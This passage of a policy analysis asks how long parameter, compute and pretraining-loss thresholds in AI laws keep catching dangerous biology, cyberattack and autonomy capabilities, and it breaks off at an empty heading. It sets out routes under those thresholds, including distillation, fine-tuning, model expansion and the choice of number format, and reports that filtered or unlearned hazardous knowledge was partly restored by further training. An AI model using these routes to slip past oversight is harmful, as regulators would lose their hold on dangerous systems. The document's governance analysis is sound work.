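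Multiple-choice questions leave out most of what makes laboratory work difficult. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) comes closer, with questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. But the test measures only written advice, not manual skill or the ability to obtain materials and notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

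In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted hands-on laboratory tasks related to working with viruses. Half could use the leading AI models of the time and half could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps, so a modest benefit remains possible. Models have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows that models with high test scores can still give little practical help.

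Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to do as well as possible on biology and cyberattack tasks, to find out how dangerous the model could become. That version still did worse than o3, a model four months older that OpenAI did not class as highly dangerous in either area.

Among chatbots of the same generation, a larger model is therefore likely to contain more dangerous biological knowledge. Size is a less certain advantage across generations, because newer small models reason better and can search for facts they don't store. None of these tests shows whether a new 30-billion-parameter model would help a novice more than a much larger model from two years earlier.

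### Models trained on DNA and proteins

Biological sequence models work much like language models, but they train on DNA, which has four letters, or protein, which has 20 standard ones. They learn to predict a missing or following letter, and to do that well they have to pick up regularities that evolution has left in the sequences. Scientists can then estimate whether a mutation does harm by comparing the probabilities of the normal and mutated sequences. Some models can also write new sequences. The same ability that helps in designing a medicine could help someone alter a toxin or a virus.

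These models are small by the standards of language models. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, has about 93 million parameters. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025 and trained on DNA from all the major branches of life, comes in versions of 7 billion and 40 billion. The larger version trained on 9.3 trillion letters, so the rule of thumb gives

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

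That is less than a fortieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which Biden's order required developers of general models to report. The order set a separate threshold of 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained primarily on biological sequences. It gave no reason, but a plausible one is that the general threshold would have missed every sequence model of the time. Sequence models also use all their compute on biology, unlike chatbots, which use most of theirs on other subjects.

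The large version of Evo 2 is well above the lower threshold. The small version trained on 2.4 trillion letters, which puts it almost exactly at the threshold of 10²³ operations. It has seven billion parameters, fewer than the "tens of billions" in the order's definition of a dangerous model.

Parameter count is a particularly poor guide to what biological sequence models can do. ProteinGym, a benchmark that compares models' predictions with laboratory measurements of mutated proteins, includes several sizes of Meta's protein model ESM-2. The version with 650 million parameters has an average correlation of about 0.41 with the measurements, slightly better than the 0.40 of the version with 15 billion. Larger versions predict the training sequences better, but beyond a certain point this doesn't help them predict the effects of mutations. A parameter threshold therefore fails to separate the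 more capable models from the less capable ones even within a single family, and a threshold low enough to include the useful models would also cover ordinary research software.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can make models of the same size differ in dangerous capability by changing their training data. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, after removing documents on dangerous biology from the data for some of them. The filtered models scored close to guessing on questions about biological threats but matched the unfiltered model on other subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on texts about dangerous biology.

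The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search. Removing knowledge after training has been less durable than filtering. Nathaniel Li and colleagues cut Yi-34B's score on the WMDP biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7%, while its MMLU score fell by only two points. Other researchers later recovered much of the suppressed knowledge with a little further training.

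The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data, and the model predicts those viruses' sequences badly. Researchers have since partly restored the ability with further training. This is one reason to expect data filtering to protect less when both the excluded data and the model's weights are public.

Filtering seems to remove less capability in cyberattack than in biology. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), Moonshot AI took cyberattack material out of the model's training, and its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the failure rate without requiring a change in the number of parameters, but K3.1 Pro still scored far above its predecessor's 33%. Filtering probably works better in biology because a developer can pick out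 the dangerous facts in the training text, but can't remove general programming skill without making the model worse at its ordinary work.

### Working alone on long tasks

In autonomous AI research and many cyberattacks, the danger comes from a model's ability to keep working without help. Researchers measure this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a Lyptus Research study using 291 cyber tasks. The leading models of February 2026 had a time horizon of about three hours, and that figure had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were also 5.7 months behind, so their time horizon at any given date was about half as long.

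If small models are about a year behind the frontier, as the harder private tests suggest, the same trend gives them about a quarter of the leading models' time horizon:

2^(−12/5.7) ≈ 0.23

Small models would have had a time horizon of around 40 minutes in February 2026 if they lag as much on long tasks as on benchmarks, but they may well lag more. Time horizons also depend heavily on how much computation a tester allows. GPT-5.3 Codex's rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with five times as many tokens.

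Open models fall behind in simulated attacks on company networks. UK AISI uses one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Irregular similarly found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as leading closed models on short technical tasks but couldn't sustain long chains of dependent steps. The simulated networks had no defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

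For AI research itself, METR found in 2025 that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models, which have 671 billion total parameters, had about the same autonomous abilities as leading models from late 2024. Most published time horizons for open models come from models of about that size. The evidence on models under 40 billion parameters is indirect, such as Gemma 4 12B's frequent failure to finish Bellam's coding tasks.

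Among models of the same generation, size probably predicts autonomy better than it predicts the ability to spot a flaw, because errors compound over a long task. This pattern does not hold between generations. GLM-5.3 completed multi-stage attacks after more training on an unchanged base model, and developers of small models can use that kind of training too.

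## A forecast of how long a parameter threshold lasts

Suppose a capability first appears in a model with a trillion parameters, and a law covers only models with at least 30 billion. If smaller models caught up as fast as they have on reasoning benchmarks, the law would start to miss capable models after about a year and a half. If they caught up at the slower pace implied by savings in training compute, that would take almost four years. If the capability depends on remembered facts, models below the threshold may never gain it.

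### The formula

Let N₀ be the parameter count of the smallest model with the capability when it first appears, N* the threshold, and H the parameter halving time in months. If H stays constant, the smallest capable model after t months has this many parameters:

n(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/H)

The threshold lapses when n(t) falls to N*, so

lapse time = H × log₂(N₀/N*)

If N₀ is one trillion parameters and the threshold N* is 30 billion, N₀/N* is about 33, and log₂ of that is 5.06. Five halvings bring the count down to about 31 billion, and it falls below the threshold soon afterwards.

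Estimates of H differ widely, and the lapse time is proportional to H:

| Source of the halving time | H | Lapse time |
|---|---|---|
| Densing law | 3.5 months | 18 months |
| Scher's 20-fold yearly compute saving | 5.6 months | 28 months |
| Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly compute saving | 9.3 months | 47 months |
| Li's obscure facts, top of the 95% interval | about 14 months | about 6 years |
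| Li's obscure facts, central estimate | almost 3 years | about 15 years |

The second and third rows convert compute into parameters with the square rule, under which compute grows with the square of parameter count. If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold each year, the parameter count needed falls by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. It therefore halves every 12/log₂(2.45) ≈ 9.3 months.

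That conversion assumes that developers train on the same amount of text per parameter every year, but Epoch AI found that amount growing 3.1-fold a year. If both trends continued, the parameter count would fall by a factor of √(6 × 3.1), or 4.3, each year, and the threshold would lapse after about 29 months. Extra text brings diminishing returns, so the threshold would probably last between 29 and 47 months for models that don't learn from a stronger one.

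The two rows on obscure facts hardly show a trend, because Li's data are equally consistent with a threshold that lasts 15 years and one that lasts indefinitely.

Lowering a threshold doesn't make it last much longer, because the formula is logarithmic. Moving it from 30 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 1.58 halvings, which is five and a half months at the densing law's rate and 15 months at the sixfold rate. The forecast also counts from when the capability appears, so a legislature that takes a year to respond has already used up part of that time.

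### Why small models seem to catch up even faster

Epoch AI found that models of up to about 40 billion parameters, the largest that fit on one gaming graphics card, trail the best models by 6 to 12 months.

The formula turns a lag into a halving time:

H = lag / log₂(N₀/N*)

If the frontier models had a trillion parameters and the small ones 40 billion, the gap is 4.64 halvings and H is 1.3 to 2.6 months. That is faster than the densing law and several times faster than the sixfold rate.

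Part of the difference comes from developers tuning small models to public tests, which seems to hide about four months of lag. Adding four months gives a lag of 10 to 16 months and an H of 2.2 to 3.4 months, close to the densing law. But the lag isn't only an effect of the tests. Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* cites many reports that open-weight models on modest home computers, if guided by suitable software, approach the best closed models of late 2025 as coding agents.

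The figure of a trillion parameters is also a guess, since the leading companies don't publish their models' sizes. A lag of 6 to 12 months would match a halving time of 3.5 months if the frontier models had 130 to 430 billion parameters, and some of them may be that size.

Even a published size can be too large to use as N₀, because N₀ should be the size of the smallest model that could have had the capability at the time, and the first model to have it is usually larger. In February 2026, Alibaba released a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 nine days before the 35-billion one. In a later update of Epoch AI's data, the larger model scored 147.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the smaller one 144.1. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so the larger model, with eleven times as many parameters, was ahead by about two and a half months of progress. The two scores' margins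 of error also overlap.

In a more extreme case, Osman (2026) says in *The Desktop Frontier* that Qwen3.6 27B beat the 397-billion-parameter model within two or three months of the larger model's release. Taken literally, that implies a halving time of less than a month. But according to the edited version of his talk, the larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning, and it uses fewer active parameters (17 billion) than the smaller one.

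A regulator who puts the first capable model's size into the formula will tend to overestimate how long the threshold lasts. If a trillion-parameter model has a capability that 300 billion parameters could have supported, the 30-billion-parameter threshold lasts about 12 months at the densing law's rate, not the 18 months calculated from the trillion-parameter model.

### A back-test on the 2023 threshold

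Biden's October 2023 order set its size threshold at "tens of billions" of parameters, which could mean as few as ten billion. The strongest model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, which had about 1.8 trillion parameters by Epoch AI's unofficial figure. Shrinking that to ten billion takes 7.5 halvings. At the densing law's rate, a model with fewer than ten billion parameters would match GPT-4 in May 2025, 26 months after its release. At the sixfold rate, this would happen around the end of 2028.

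The table compares GPT-4 with small models on four tests. GPT-4's MMLU score comes from *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and its Capabilities Index score comes from Epoch AI's 2025 data. Its other two scores come from Epoch AI's graphics-card study, which tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The scores for the two smallest Qwen models come from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Months are counted from GPT-4's release.

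| Test | GPT-4 | Earliest listed match under 30 billion parameters | Earliest listed match under 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 31% | Phi 3 Medium (14 billion), 33%, 13 months | Qwen2.5 7B, 36%, 18 months |
| LMArena | 1,275 | Gemma 2 27B, 1,286, 15 months | None by August 2025, when the best had 1,225 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.7 | Phi-4 (15 billion), 130.1, 21 months | None by autumn 2025, when the best had 119.3 |
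| MMLU | 86.4% | Qwen3 8B, 87.5%, 25 months | Qwen3 8B, 87.5%, 25 months |

The densing law's rate gave good forecasts. For the ten-billion threshold, the forecast was 26 months, and the observed times were 18 and 25 months on the two tests that small models passed. For a 30-billion threshold, the forecast was 21 months, and the observed times ranged from 13 to 25 months. The sixfold rate gave forecasts that were years too long.

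However, the results for GPQA Diamond and MMLU overstate how well the small models do. GPT-4 did little better than chance on GPQA, and the evidence from that test became much stronger only in April 2025, when *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) reported 52% for a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Qwen3 8B's MMLU result comes from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test, and the model reasoned at length before answering, which GPT-4 did not. Qwen3 8B scored 79.5% when it answered directly. Late in 2025, the highest score in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) for a model of eight billion parameters or fewer that answered directly was still 84.9%.

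No model below ten billion parameters on Epoch AI's lists had matched GPT-4 in LMArena's votes or on the Capabilities Index. The lists include few small reasoning models, so an unlisted one may have matched it.

GPT-4 had been out for seven months when Biden signed the order. Counting from the signing, the ten-billion-parameter threshold lasted 11 months on GPQA and 18 months on MMLU, while the order stayed in force for just under 15 months. This comparison tests only the formula's timing, not whether the order let a real danger through.

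### What other forecasters expect

In 2026, several people published forecasts of when small computers will run models as good as that year's best. Their forecasts are mostly in terms of memory, which can be converted into parameters.

Osman, who runs a company that helps customers run AI on their own hardware, predicts that a single RTX 5090 card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months after his talk. He relies on the densing law and calls the date conservative. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion total parameters, and the card fits 40 billion, so the parameter count needed for the same capability would have to halve 4.2 times. That would take 15 months under the densing law, while Osman's 18 months imply an H of 4.3 months. At the sixfold rate, it would take until 2029.

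In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder forecasts when an ordinary MacBook Air will run a model as good as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. He assumes that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months and that laptops don't improve, which he considers cautious. His dates are for equal benchmark scores, and he expects equal performance in real work to take another 6 to 12 months.

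The formula gives a similar date for benchmark scores. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold about 20 billion parameters at four bits each and still have room for other software. If Fable 5 has between one and ten trillion parameters, a 20-billion-parameter model would match its scores between early 2028 and early 2029 at the densing law's rate, or in the early 2030s at the sixfold rate.

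The blogger solresol made a forecast in July 2026 by adding up delays. Open-weight models follow the closed frontier by 4 to 8 months, and models for consumer graphics cards follow the open-weight ones by another 10 to 20, for a total of 14 to 28 months. Models for ordinary office computers come a year after that. The blogger therefore expects a model like Claude Mythos to run on a consumer graphics card in 2028 or perhaps 2029, and one like Fable 5 to run on office desktops in late 2029.

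The blogger admits to being a terrible forecaster who is usually too cautious, and one of the predictions already looks late. The blogger expected open-weight models to become capable of serious cyberattack between April and August 2027, but researchers used GLM-5.3 to break into Firefox in the autumn of 2026.

Other forecasts are less useful for judging a parameter threshold. In an X post quoted by Hesamation (2026), Yuchen Jin predicted that a gaming PC would run a model like Fable 5 by the end of 2027. Jin's starting point was that such a PC already runs DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, that model needs about 140 gigabytes, so most of it has to sit in the PC's ordinary memory. Jin's forecast could therefore come true with a model about nine times the size of a 30-billion-parameter threshold.

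*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* extrapolates from a 128-gigabyte laptop's best score of 47 on the Artificial Analysis index to about 75 by May 2027, assuming that design improvements continue and nobody rescales the index. *The LLM Time Machine* forecasts that models on a similar machine will equal closed models on every standard benchmark by April 2028. Models can easily match each other on an old test once they all score near the top, and closed models were already scoring 85% to 87% on GPQA Diamond in mid-2025.

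The forecasts that can be converted into parameters imply halving times of about four months or a little more, which supports the densing law's rate over the sixfold rate. But the forecasters extrapolate from overlapping trends in public tests, and Osman uses the densing law itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

### What could change the pace

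The formula assumes a constant halving time, but it could lengthen because developers can't keep tripling the text per parameter every year and discoveries as large as the Transformer are rare. Reasoning training also produced a large jump that may not repeat. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the four-billion-parameter model scored 55.9% on GPQA in April 2025. An updated version labelled July 2025 scored 65.8%, above the eight-billion model's 62.0% from April, so the parameter count needed to reach that level halved in about three months. But the four-billion model in the Qwen3-VL series, which also handles images, scored 64.1% that autumn, slightly below the July score.

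Halving the number of parameters needed for a given capability also seems to get harder as models shrink. Among the reasoning versions of Qwen3 from April 2025, the model with four billion parameters scored six points lower on GPQA than the one with eight billion, and the model with 1.7 billion scored 16 points lower than the one with four billion. A threshold of five billion parameters may therefore last longer than the formula suggests.

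Restricting access to strong models would mostly delay distillation by a fixed amount. A developer who can't train on a closed model's outputs has to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, which takes roughly 4 to 10 months on current evidence, and can then distill from that model instead. The delay would become permanent only if developers stopped publishing strong open-weight models.

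AI systems that do AI research could shorten the halving time, and small models are the easiest place for them to start. At 400 tokens per parameter, training a model with three billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and training one with 100 billion takes about a thousand times as much. An automated laboratory could test a thousand training recipes in full runs of the small model with the compute needed for one run of the large one. Some of those recipes would work only at small scale, but they would still be useful to someone who wants a capable small model.

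A changing pace has a large effect on the forecast. If the halving time itself halves every year, the number of halvings completed after t years is

(12/H) × (2^t − 1) / ln 2

Here H is the halving time at the start. The lapse time for the trillion-parameter capability falls from 18 months to 12 at the densing law's rate, and from 47 months to 23 at the sixfold rate. If the halving time doubles every year instead, the total is

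(12/H) × (1 − 2^(−t)) / ln 2

The total number of halvings never exceeds 4.95 when H starts at 3.5 months, so the smallest capable model would shrink to about 32 billion parameters and stop there, just above the threshold.

### Lapse times by type of capability

The estimates below assume that a capability first appears in a model with a trillion total parameters and that the threshold is 30 billion. They count time from the day the capability appears. Only the rows on benchmarks and factual recall are based on a measured trend in parameters. The other rows are judgements that draw on those trends.

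For cyberattack, the central estimate is 22 months, which is the densing law's 18 plus four for test tuning, because small models have roughly kept up with larger ones of the same year on short hacking challenges. Small models will probably take longer to catch up on long tasks, because errors accumulate over many steps.

| Capability | Central estimate | Plausible range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
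| Mathematics, science questions and short programming tasks | 1.5 years | 6 months to 2.5 years | Densing law, the 6 to 12 month lag, and Scher's compute saving |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 2 years | 1 to 4 years | Densing law plus test tuning, with the sixfold rate as the slow end |
| Long tasks without human help, including AI research | 3 years | 1.5 to 5 years or more | Scher's and Ho and colleagues' compute savings, with no direct tests of small models |
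| Help with biological weapons, using search or extra training on the subject | 3 years | 1.5 to 6 years | Reasoning improves quickly, and documents or specialised training supply the facts |
| Help with biological weapons from memory alone | No lapse in sight | 6 years or more | Li's flat trend for obscure facts |
| Predicting the effects of mutations in proteins | Already lapsed | None | Useful protein models with under a billion parameters |

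## Training compute and pretraining loss as triggers

Training compute reflects how much text a developer trained the model on, which a parameter count leaves out. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now rely mainly on compute. Compute is a better proxy than size, but better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models fall below the main American compute threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based on pretraining loss.

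A developer can estimate compute before training starts, from the size of the cluster and the length of the run:

training compute ≈ chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Ten thousand of them running at 35% of peak speed reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 33 days. A company has to reserve the chips and electricity well before that, so it knows in advance whether a run will cross a threshold. A regulator can also check the company's figure against its cloud provider's records.

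### Thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Documentation duties | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment, security and incident reporting | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Public reports on new models | In force since January 2026 |
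| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Safety duties for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's higher threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. California counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as from the original training run. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

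The Commission can change the EU figure itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large American developers, 凤凰网 reports. A draft federal bill with that figure circulated in Congress in October. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attributed the draft to Anthropic and warned that it would eventually cover far smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Three days later, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would revise a leaked bill,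 apparently the same one, after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

Sacks is probably right that a fixed threshold covers more companies over time. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, and cheaper chips let more developers use that much compute. A fixed compute threshold catches more ordinary models as chips get cheaper, and it misses a growing number of capable ones as methods improve.

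### The case for a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute as a trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that compute correlates with capability, that developers can calculate it early, and that outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold also leaves small companies alone, since very large training runs are expensive. But they consider compute too crude a measure to determine what safeguards a model needs. They think crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the safeguards should depend on the test results.

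Used this way, the threshold can tolerate false alarms, but a dangerous model below it would go untested. Earlier work by Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown partly addresses this problem. It argues that when training becomes more efficient, smaller developers gain capabilities that already exist, while the largest developers use the same improvement to reach new ones. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first in the largest training runs, and governments would have some time to prepare before smaller models caught up. On this view, a compute threshold works if it catches the first model with a capability, even if it misses later ones.

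Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory Cohere For AI, objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Setting a fixed threshold means assuming that people can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and Hooker argues that they have a poor record of doing so. She recommends thresholds that change with the models developers are releasing, and an index that combines several measures of risk.

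Events since 2024 have mostly supported Hooker's claim of instability, since reasoning models gained a great deal from training and computation after pretraining. Her moving threshold would fix the problem Sacks raised, because it would rise with the field. But it would miss small models that became dangerous, and it would miss more of them as it rose. The argument for using a threshold as a first filter depends on whether the first model with a dangerous capability will still be one of the most expensive to train.

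### How quickly a compute threshold lapses

Let C₀ be the compute used to train the first model with a capability, T the threshold, and s the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. The threshold lapses after

ln(C₀/T) / ln(s) years

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability first reached with 10²⁶ operations needs only 10²⁵ after ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. New models with that capability can then be trained below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. They can be trained below California's threshold of 10²⁶ almost immediately, because the first model was already at that threshold.

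| Yearly saving in compute | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 40 months |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months |
| 10-fold (Ho's later best guess) | 12 months |
| 20-fold (Scher, for models catching up) | 9 months |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 7 months |

At the sixfold annual rate, lowering a threshold tenfold keeps it useful for 15 more months, but it also brings in every ordinary model between the old threshold and the new one.

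By the time the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP no longer covered every model as capable as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twice the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 3.4 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold, and scored about seven points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gap did little harm because GPT-4's abilities no longer worried regulators much, but the threshold can fail in the same way for capabilities that do worry them.

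### Four routes under the threshold

Better methods erode a threshold even if nobody is trying to avoid it. Developers can also add capability in ways that a count of training compute largely misses. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos describe four in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025):

- Fine-tuning gives an existing model further training, usually for a small fraction of the original compute.
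- Model reuse means using an existing model to help train a new one, as in distillation.
- Model expansion enlarges a model that a developer has already trained, which saves some of the compute of training a large one from the start.
- Extra computation at run time improves the answers without any more training.

Both EU and California law count fine-tuning by the original developer toward their training-compute thresholds. But under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Distilling R1's reasoning into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took less than half a percent of the compute used to train that Llama model. Neither law counts run-time computation, which is hard to include because it depends on how each customer uses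 the model.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many had taken far less. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it isn't low because Anthropic left out the later stages of training.

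Kaplan attributes this to fast algorithmic progress. According to 凤凰网, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶, even with no limit on the pace of its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Much of that compute goes into learning how to train a model, which a threshold on the final training run doesn't count.

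In an early 2025 note quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic expected its later models to be much bigger, but most of those it released in 2026 were still under 10²⁶.

A Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under California's definition, so SB 53 doesn't require a public report before its release. The EU's threshold may still cover it, since "far less than 10²⁶" could fall on either side of 10²⁵. Anthropic has an interest here because it wants the American threshold lowered to 10²⁵, but only Anthropic knows the real figures.

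Commenters on the forum LessWrong mostly discussed international agreements. backslashN worried that proposals to limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters would fail if dangerous models no longer needed such clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that governments monitored every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

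Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ and newer methods save a factor of three, matching it would still take about 10²⁶. Starting from 3 × 10²⁶ in the formula above, at the sixfold rate, the compute needed to match Fable 5 would fall to 10²⁶ about seven months after its release in June 2026, and to 10²⁵ in spring 2028. Monitoring large clusters would therefore remain somewhat useful for a year or two, but a threshold of 10²⁶ would be of very little use.

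Nesov's estimates also show that the unit is ambiguous. Chips perform eight-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones, usually by a factor of two, but by a factor of 4.4 on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. California's definition doesn't specify precision, so for the same cluster running for the same time, a developer's choice of number format could change the legal total enough to decide whether a model crosses the threshold.

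### When compute outlasts a parameter threshold

A compute threshold works better than a parameter threshold when developers shrink a model by training it on more text. In the forecast for a trillion-parameter capability and a 30-billion-parameter threshold, growth in text per parameter reduced how long the threshold would last from 47 months to 29 at the sixfold rate. An equivalent compute threshold, set at 1/1,100 of the first model's compute, would still last 47 months because training on the extra text adds to total compute.

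Actual compute thresholds are much closer to the frontier than that, so they lapse within about 15 months. Training an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model on 400 tokens per parameter takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Training it as heavily as Llama 3 8B, at 1,875 tokens per parameter, would take almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP.

For mixture-of-experts models, a parameter threshold can work better than a compute threshold. A threshold of 30 billion total parameters easily covers DeepSeek-V3, which the EU's compute threshold misses. A rule that covers models crossing either threshold would include both DeepSeek-V3 and a small, heavily trained model. Both would escape a rule that requires crossing the two thresholds together, just as Biden's definition required a model to meet all its conditions.

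Both triggers fail when a developer improves a model after pretraining with little extra training compute, through distillation, better tools or longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning adds to the compute total, but not necessarily in proportion to the capability gained. Both triggers also miss biological sequence models, unless a law sets a separate threshold for them.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

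Kaplan thinks pretraining loss reflects a model's capability much better than total compute does. Loss falls when pretraining improves, whether through size, data or algorithms. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that Transformers with the same loss performed equally well on other tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. A small model that catches up with a large one in pretraining would therefore reach a loss threshold but stay below a parameter threshold.

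On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss as a trigger. Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity (another way to express loss) and other measurements. They would not train past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to 凤凰网, Pachocki favours loss because it sums up general ability in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling the way benchmarks do, and is available before the potentially risky stage of reinforcement learning. Loss can also warn of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test.

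*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, and OpenAI has an unreleased model at 0.732. Small differences in loss can matter a great deal. The typical probability a model gives the right token is about 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 48% for the unreleased model, and 50% or 51% in Pachocki's range.

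Developers may reach that range soon. Cotra and Denain found that loss has fallen seven times faster since February 2026, based on 13 models' losses on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take almost a year and a half at the earlier pace but takes two and a half months at the recent one, so OpenAI could get there in February 2027. Developers may agree to a limit that seems far off, then reach it before they have any of the monitoring tools they were meant to have before going past it.

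The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts Ord is right. He also reports that OpenAI admits the sample of text is small. Another criticism is that recent models train on more code, which would improve their results on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured open-weight models on web text, code and a mixture of other data, and got similar results on all three. That makes the criticism less likely to explain OpenAI's curve but doesn't rule it out.

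### Gains that a loss limit misses

Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is stronger.

Ivanov fitted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models with a formula based on pretraining loss and release date. The models had 8 billion to one trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast.

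These rates give a rough estimate of how long a loss limit would work. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at an ECI score of 180 and the best model the limit allows scores 170. Developers would close the gap in about nine months without the limit and about 17 months with it, when they could use only reinforcement learning and other gains that leave the loss unchanged. Ivanov isn't sure that the result holds for the leading closed models. A real limit would also push developers to put more effort into those gains, which could shorten the delay.

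In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. These could then build more capable systems despite a limit on pretraining perplexity.

### Gaming and comparing loss

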